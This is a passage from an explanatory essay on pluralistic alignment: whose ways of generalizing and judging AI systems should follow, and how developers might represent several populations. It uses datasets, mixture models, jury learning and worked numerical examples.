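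Some disagreement would probably remain even with accurate prediction and shared concepts. People can all understand what a mistake is and still disagree about how much it excuses. It also wouldn't be fair to follow the user, because the user might be the man who threw the punch.

If a developer follows the majority, the result depends on which majority they choose. Mistakes were a weaker excuse in most of the ten societies, but eight of the ten were small-scale, so a majority of societies may not be a majority of people. A worldwide vote could also impose a standard on a town where hardly anyone accepts it.

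Experts have some advantages even here. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* asked judges, attorneys and laypeople to rate how wrong various harmful acts were. Gruesome descriptions led laypeople to rate the acts as worse, but made no reliable difference to the judges or attorneys. A developer who wants labels that don't depend on lurid wording has a reason to prefer lawyers. But their consistency doesn't make them right about how much a mistake should excuse, and they are trained in one legal system. Gabriel also asks who would count as the expert if AI should learn from a moral expert.

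The people who will live with the judgment seem to have a better claim. Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue that communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. If the man, the stranger and their neighbours all think he owes an apology and compensation, it is hard to see why annotators on another continent should overrule them.

This answer is harder to apply when the man and the stranger come from communities with different standards, because both are affected. A community can also agree on something cruel. Gabriel thinks we may need to build limits into AI to prevent oppressive or harmful practices, even widely supported ones. He looks for these limits in principles, such as basic human rights, that people can accept for different reasons. Such principles would rule out a revenge killing, but probably wouldn't determine how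 sorry the man should be.

A more ambitious answer is to follow the judgment that people would endorse on reflection. Its best-known version in AI is the "coherent extrapolated volition" that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. The market example shows the appeal, since the stranger might soften on learning that the man was terrified for his son. But Yudkowsky's definition covers only wishes that converge after this reflection, so it gives no guidance if they don't. Leibo and colleagues object in a 2024 paper that the proposal treats every moral disagreement as ultimately a misunderstanding or a failure to think hard enough.

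Reflection may not produce agreement about inductive inference either. Goodman held that we justify our inferences by changing any general rule that leads to a conclusion we can't accept and giving up any conclusion that breaks a rule we won't change. Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that some people could do this carefully and still accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely on the next spin of a fair roulette wheel. If so, reflection can leave an error in place, and people who start with different habits may end up with different rules.

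### Does a way of generalizing deserve respect?

Gabriel objects to imposing one moral view because people are free and equal and hold different reasonable values. This objection might seem to extend to inductive biases, making it wrong to impose one population's way of grouping cows for the same reason it is wrong to impose its religion.

The comparison fails where evidence can settle the question. A patient who feels sure that his mole is harmless deserves respect and should decide whether to have a biopsy, but that doesn't mean a program should give his hunch any weight when it estimates the risk of cancer. He would presumably agree, because he wants the estimate to be right and would give up a habit of thought if it kept leading to mistakes. Values are different because someone who suffers for being honest needn't conclude that it was a mistake to value honesty.

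Some ways of generalizing also harm other people. If most people in a population judge individuals by group stereotypes, that is no reason for a system to do the same. Gabriel makes a similar point about preferences, some of which are malicious or concern other people's private lives.

The case for respect is stronger where outcomes don't settle whose way of generalizing is better. If household robots generalize the way one population does, its members can say "anything like this" and get what they want, while everyone else has to list the objects one by one. That extra work is unfair even if both groups have the same values. Leibo and colleagues (2024) observe that any decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and that a society needs to keep the losers engaged.

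The way people generalize can also be part of their way of life. Menominee fishers may rate the sturgeon as such a good example of a fish partly because some Menominee people regard it as sacred. A tutor that marked this rating wrong would be dismissing something that matters to them, and measuring sturgeon could not show that the tutor was right.

There is also a practical reason to preserve different biases. In the earlier example, Ines missed 30% of cancers and Omar missed 10%. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 3% of cancers, so a clinic that follows up whatever either of them flags will find more cancers than it would with one doctor, though it will also do more unnecessary biopsies. But if Omar learned to catch everything that Ines catches, the clinic would no longer need her way of looking at moles. The Menominee fishers' claim doesn't depend on whether their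 biases are useful to anyone else.

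## What a pluralistic alternative would need

A developer who can't justify following one population could try to build a system that represents several, an approach called pluralistic alignment. Nearly all the research on it concerns opinions and values, but much of it also applies to how people generalize.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

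Suppose 60% of a population would match a cow with a chicken and 40% would match it with grass. If someone asks what goes with a cow, the three kinds of model respond differently:

| Kind of model | Response | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | A chicken, because both are animals, or grass, because cows eat it | Explaining and advising |
| Steerable | Grass, for a user who groups things that occur together | Helping one person |
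| Distributional | A chicken in 60% of runs and grass in 40% | Predicting a population's answers |

The distributional model would be a poor assistant, though it may sound the most democratic. If it answered users at random in these proportions, its answer would match the user's 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for a model that always answered "chicken".

Matching the share of answers on each triad isn't enough for generalization either, because the same 60% could come from people who each answer consistently or from people who each vary their answers. A distributional model also has to reproduce how each person's answers are correlated across triads, such as whether people who pair the cow with the chicken also pair a carrot with peas.

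An Overton-pluralistic model needs a standard for what is reasonable. Without one, it could present weak answers as if they were as good as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. They suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support.

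Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose measuring both coverage and validity. If the reasonable answers are the chicken and the grass, a model that lists the chicken, the grass and the moon has full coverage, but only two-thirds of its answers are valid. A model that lists only the chicken has full validity but half the coverage. Even a list with full coverage and validity is little use to a robot that must either throw something away or keep it.

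Steering how a model generalizes requires more than steering its opinions. For a user who groups things by relation, a model could match a cow with grass only because someone had labelled that triad. To generalize as the user does, it must also match a bee with honey rather than an ant, and group by relation even when nobody has labelled the items.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026. Only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to measure it against. Of these, 18 attempted distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism, with some attempting more than one. None of the four Overton works examined which answers are reasonable within a particular country or group. A developer who wanted to know whether "grass" is a reasonable answer in one place but not in another would therefore find little earlier work to use.

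The technique is developing. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, combined models of different communities and needed another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several views by itself.

### Questions that separate the biases

A question can reveal annotators' biases only if people with different biases would answer it differently. Hardly anyone would match a cow with a violin instead of a horse, so that triad can't distinguish people who match by kind from people who match by relation. Chatbot developers face the same problem, because a model usually writes the answers that annotators compare, and those answers may not differ in ways that reveal the annotators' biases.

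*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday prompts, and the researchers had selected some of the responses to express different values. For example, someone who is grieving might prefer comfort that mentions faith or comfort that doesn't.

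People's preferences varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values. Standard training methods could then teach models preferences that they had failed to teach using the independently written answers. An AI judge chose the preferred answers in these experiments, so they show what a model can learn from varied comparisons but don't show which answers annotators would have chosen.

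Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see where people disagree.

Asking a model for diverse values wouldn't help much with triads, because neither "chicken" nor "grass" expresses a value. A developer would need answers that follow different relations, and people from the populations concerned should propose them. Mihalcea and colleagues cite as examples two image datasets, MaRVL and CVQA, for which native speakers helped select the concepts, questions and pictures.

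Choosing triads on which populations disagree exaggerates how much they disagree in general. The developer would need a second set of triads, chosen without regard to disagreement, to estimate the general level.

### Whom to ask, and how many

Nationality is too crude a description of annotators. American park workers reasoned about diseases more like Itza' elders than like American students, so a developer should also record people's schooling, languages, work and experience with the subject.

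The PRISM dataset partly meets this need. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, which includes their age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity, countries of birth and residence, and a description of their values in their own words. The basic questions cover whether people are employed but not what work they do. All participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

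A developer also needs enough people in each group. Suppose one population makes thematic choices 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. The number of independent judgments needed from each group is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the groups don't really differ. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference if it exists. The rest of the formula compares the random variation in people's choices with the size of the difference. If the difference were only five percentage points, the study would need about four times as many judgments.

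These figures assume that every judgment is independent, which is true only if each person judges one triad. If each person judges *m* triads and the correlation between any two of their answers is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ:

| Triads per person | Correlation (ρ) | Judgments per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 385 | 385 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,117 | 56 |
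| 20 | 0.3 | 2,580 | 129 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 11,820 | 119 |

Giving each person 20 triads instead of one greatly reduces the number of people needed. Going from 20 to 100 hardly helps when the correlation is 0.3, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people. More triads would still make the results less dependent on the particular ones chosen.

PRISM averages 20 people per country of birth, but a large share were born in the United Kingdom or the United States, so most countries have too few people for such a comparison. Community Alignment averages about 720 per country, which would be plenty. But neither dataset contains triads. Both record which answers people like, mostly on everyday or controversial topics, so they can't separate people's inductive biases from their values.

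### Keeping people apart in a model

Even a broad, well-documented sample is of little use if the developer pools it into one reward model, because pooling discards the record of who chose what. One alternative is a mixture model, which treats users as belonging to several types and estimates each user's type.

Suppose a household robot is learning where people keep things. It could put coffee with other dry food (a match by kind) or next to the coffee machine (a match by relation). Among the people it serves, 80% lean towards kind and 20% towards relation, and everyone follows their leaning 75% of the time. A new user puts the coffee next to the machine, the dishcloth next to the sink and the dog food next to the dog's bowl.

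The robot can update after each choice with Bayes' rule. The odds that the user leans towards relation start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A choice by relation is three times as likely from someone with that leaning (0.75 against 0.25), so each one triples the odds:

| Choices by relation so far | Probability that the user leans towards relation | Probability that the next choice is by relation |
|---|---|---|
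| 0 | 20% | 35% |
| 1 | 43% | 46% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 87% | 69% |

If the fourth choice were by kind, the odds would return to where they were after two choices. The last column cannot exceed 75%, because even people who lean towards relation sometimes choose by kind.

A realistic model must also allow for differences between items, since people's answers to triads depended more on the triad than on the person. Suppose 95% of users who lean towards relation keep dog food by the bowl, as do 85% of those who lean towards kind. If a user made this choice first, the probability that they lean towards relation would rise only from 20% to 22%. The robot learns most from items on which the two groups differ.

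Small groups need different treatment. If a village provides only 12 judgments and 9 are thematic, its true rate could be well below 75%. A hierarchical model assumes that each group's rate is probably close to the average across groups, then adjusts that estimate using the group's own data. Suppose the average is 50% and this assumption counts for as much as 20 judgments. The estimate for the village is then (9 + 10) / (12 + 20), or about 59%. With 1,200 judgments and 900 thematic choices, it would be about 75%.

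The right weight for the average depends on how much well-measured groups differ from one another. Wu and Bodhwani recommend this approach for small groups as long as developers state their assumptions. Developers should state them because the approach makes every small group look more like the rest, so it would take more data to show that a village really is unusual.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has already modelled individuals in a related way. Its data came from 17,280 people who rated how toxic 107,620 social media comments were, with five ratings for each comment. The model adapts a method that streaming services use to predict which films a person will like. It learns about each annotator from that person's ratings, from ratings by people with similar backgrounds, and from the text of the comments, so it can predict how someone would rate a comment that nobody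 has rated.

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with separate components for three dimensions of communication, such as how people relate to each other. The model outperformed other methods on tests of cultural understanding. But the components don't correspond to populations, so a developer couldn't use them to look up how a particular group generalizes.

### Unknown users and shared decisions

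The robot has to do something before it knows a user well. It could start from the population's average, but it would sometimes do better to ask. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause is greater than the inconvenience of the question.

Suppose looking for misplaced coffee takes a user 60 seconds and answering a question takes 20. The robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in three. With the new user, that chance is 35% at the start, 46% after one choice and 40% after two, so the robot should ask each time. After three choices it is 31%, so the robot should go ahead without asking. If a mistake meant throwing away someone's tablets, the robot should ask even at a much lower risk.

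This only works if the system's confidence is accurate. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy when models predicted individual people's answers in a number task. For Google's Gemma 3, the average gap was about 3 percentage points after pretraining and 16 after the usual instruction tuning, which trains a model to be a chatbot. A robot based on the instruction-tuned version could easily fail to ask when it should. Instruction tuning also widened the gap for Qwen3, but Llama 3.1 was well calibrated before and after.

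When several people share a system, learning about each of them doesn't determine what it should do. Suppose three flatmates rate two ways of arranging their kitchen from 1 to 10. They give 9, 9 and 1 to arranging it by kind, and 6, 6 and 4 to arranging it by relation. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues discuss a family of rules for combining such ratings:

*W* = ((*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*)^(1/(1−α))

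Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the individual ratings, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. When α is 0, *W* is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the formula doesn't apply, so *W* is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the ratings. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

| Rule | Arranged by kind | Arranged by relation |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6.3 | 5.3 |
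| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Lowest rating (α → ∞) | 1 | 4 |

The average favours arranging the kitchen by kind, and the other two rules favour arranging it by relation. All three assume that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which may not be true.

Jury learning gives developers another way to make such a choice openly. A developer fills twelve seats by specifying the jurors' characteristics. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. In a trial, moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original training data implied. These juries changed 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

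Who sits on the jury can also depend on the question. A developer could reserve seats for people who work with trees when the question is about tree diseases, but not when it is about what counts as rubbish. The reasons for giving one party's judgment more weight have to come from outside the system.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much it matters who chooses a language model. They repeatedly drew small groups from PRISM, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how satisfied other people would be with it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated worse. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of 100 White Americans picked models that slightly raised average satisfaction across the American sample but lowered it among non-White Americans. In the American sample, people chose even the most popular model over three random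 alternatives only 45% of the time.

### Testing on new cases

A model can match a population's known answers without generalizing as its members do. If it matches the cow with the chicken and the carrot with peas, it may have memorized both answers or learned to choose things people often eat. Only new triads would show whether it matches by kind. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar problem with decisions in organizations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy even though some matched the organization's way of deciding much better than others.

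Wu and Bodhwani point out that new questions, new groups and later dates test different abilities, so success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. Averages can also mislead. If one group makes thematic choices 80% of the time and another 20%, a model that swaps the two rates will still match the overall average of 50%. The test should also include questions on which the groups agree, to check that the model doesn't predict a difference where there is none.

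The number game is the best existing test of this kind. People see a few numbers produced by a hidden program and judge whether it is likely to produce another. In an example from *CogGym* (2026), they see 15, 39 and 35 and are asked about 41. Both "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties" fit the examples. Only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten of their runs. *CogGym* selected this case because the models disagreed so strongly with people, so it isn't typical, but it clearly shows people and models generalizing differently from the same examples.

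In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues used the game to test whether models could learn one person's way of generalizing. A model saw some of a person's answers and predicted the next one. Their training method gives a model many sequences of this kind from other tasks, each from a single person or source, so that it learns to adjust its expectations as examples come in. The number game was not among the training tasks. The table shows the share of answers that each version of a model predicted correctly:

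| Model | Pretraining only | Instruction tuning | Spectrum tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.3% | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

Spectrum tuning clearly helped Gemma and made little difference to Qwen. The researchers also tested how closely each model matched the share of people who said yes. Instruction tuning made the match clearly worse, while spectrum tuning left it about as close as it was after pretraining. In an earlier test on opinion surveys, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues likewise found that nearly all the models they compared were further from the human answers after alignment training.

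These results do concern generalization, but they can't show whether a model represents people in different countries. *CogGym*, *Spectrum Tuning* and *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate people, all use number-game data that Bigelow and Piantadosi published in 2016. According to *SimBench*, the data come from 575 people in the United States. The records include each person's state, age group, gender and education, so researchers could still compare groups of Americans, such as those with more and less schooling.

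*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) fitted a Bayesian model to people's ratings in the game and tested it on ratings left out of the fitting. It modelled the average of eight people, so it produced a single set of expectations for everyone. With enough people in several countries, researchers could fit a separate prior for each population and check which prior best predicted each population's answers to new sets of numbers. Using numbers would also reduce the effect of local experience with cows and grass, though not of schooling in mathematics.

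### Stereotypes and individuals

A system that adapts to populations might treat each person as a typical member of a group. A user from Beijing who matches by kind could reasonably object if a chatbot kept offering thematic answers because of where they live. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a group can make this worse. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies in which such answers captured only a group's average or reproduced outsiders' stereotypes of it. Many people also belong to more than one culture, as Mihalcea and colleagues note.

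In the jury learning study, information about an annotator's groups made predictions of their toxicity ratings more accurate, but adding information about the individual reduced the error by more than twice as much. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model that made one prediction for everyone was wrong by 0.90 on average. A version that used each annotator's groups was wrong by 0.81, and the full version, which also learned about each individual, was wrong by 0.61.

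A person's own choices can quickly outweigh a group label in the kitchen example too. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another lean towards relation. Learning which group a user belongs to changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, while a single choice changes them by a factor of 3. A developer could therefore use group averages only as a starting point, or leave out labels and ask each new user a few questions. The second option avoids assumptions about where someone comes from, but the system would still start from some average, and people far from that average would have to correct the system more often.

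Ignoring groups doesn't protect people from group averages either. The standard model in the jury study had an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for White annotators, because its single prediction was closer to how White annotators rated comments. With individual modelling, the errors fell to 0.65 and 0.60.

### Cost, consistency and accuracy

Collecting data from many populations is expensive, but for triads the annotators' pay would be a small part of the cost. Suppose 129 people in each of ten groups spend five minutes each judging 20 triads. That comes to about 108 hours of work, which would cost between $3,000 and $10,000 at the rates paid for Community Alignment ($28 to $90 an hour). Translating the materials and interviewing people who aren't online would probably cost more. A developer would also have to repeat the work for other tasks, since it can't infer how a population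 explains behaviour from that population's answers to triads.

Another objection is that AI would treat users differently. If two flatmates gave a robot the same instruction, it might clear away different things for each of them. That is a fault when there is a correct answer, as when a program estimates the risk of cancer. But when the answer depends on what a user means, treating people alike should mean understanding each of them equally well.

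The objection is stronger when the answer given to one person affects someone else. If a chatbot told a man that his mistake excused punching a stranger, and told the stranger that it didn't, each would go into the argument believing that an impartial adviser agreed with him. In such cases, the system needs either a single rule for both people or an Overton-pluralistic answer that explains where people disagree. A distributional model would be worse still, since the same person could get a different answer by asking again.

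Whether pluralism reduces accuracy depends on what the developer measures. Gordon and colleagues predicted the average toxicity rating of comments that ten people had rated. The standard model was wrong by 0.41, and the model that predicted each person's rating separately was wrong by 0.27. Modeling individuals therefore improved even the prediction of averages, which pooling is meant for, partly because that model's input identified the ten raters.

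Spectrum-tuned models did about as well on standard tests of general ability as models with only pretraining, but usually worse than instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that developers might have to use different models for different purposes or combine them. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much ability a leading commercial system would lose.

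### If nothing changes

Keeping a single pooled target also has a drawback. Sourati and colleagues argue that language models are making human expression and thought more uniform. Models learn to favour common ways of continuing a text, and training on human feedback tends to narrow their output further. People then use the same few models to write and think, and pick up patterns from the models' output. Later models are trained on the text those people write.

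The evidence of declining variety is strongest for writing. In studies that Sourati and colleagues review, text written by models varies less in style and vocabulary than human text, which makes it harder to infer anything about the author. College application essays written by models resembled those of affluent applicants and differed less from one another than human essays did. Style has also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing as people have started using these models.

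The evidence that people's reasoning is converging is much weaker. Sourati and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason in explicit steps could discourage more intuitive or associative thinking, but they present this as a risk rather than an observed effect. People whose emails have started to sound like a chatbot's may still group things by how they relate, such as matching a cow with grass.

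If ways of generalizing did converge, developers would find it harder to build a pluralistic system later. Such a system has to learn each population's habits from that population's text and judgments, and both would already reflect how earlier models generalize. That is a reason to collect judgments soon, including from people who rarely use AI.

Pluralism could also narrow people's thinking. A steerable assistant that always generalized as its user did would be easy to work with, but the user might never encounter another view of the question. An Overton-pluralistic answer avoids this when the user wants advice, because someone who expects to hear about the chicken also hears about the grass.
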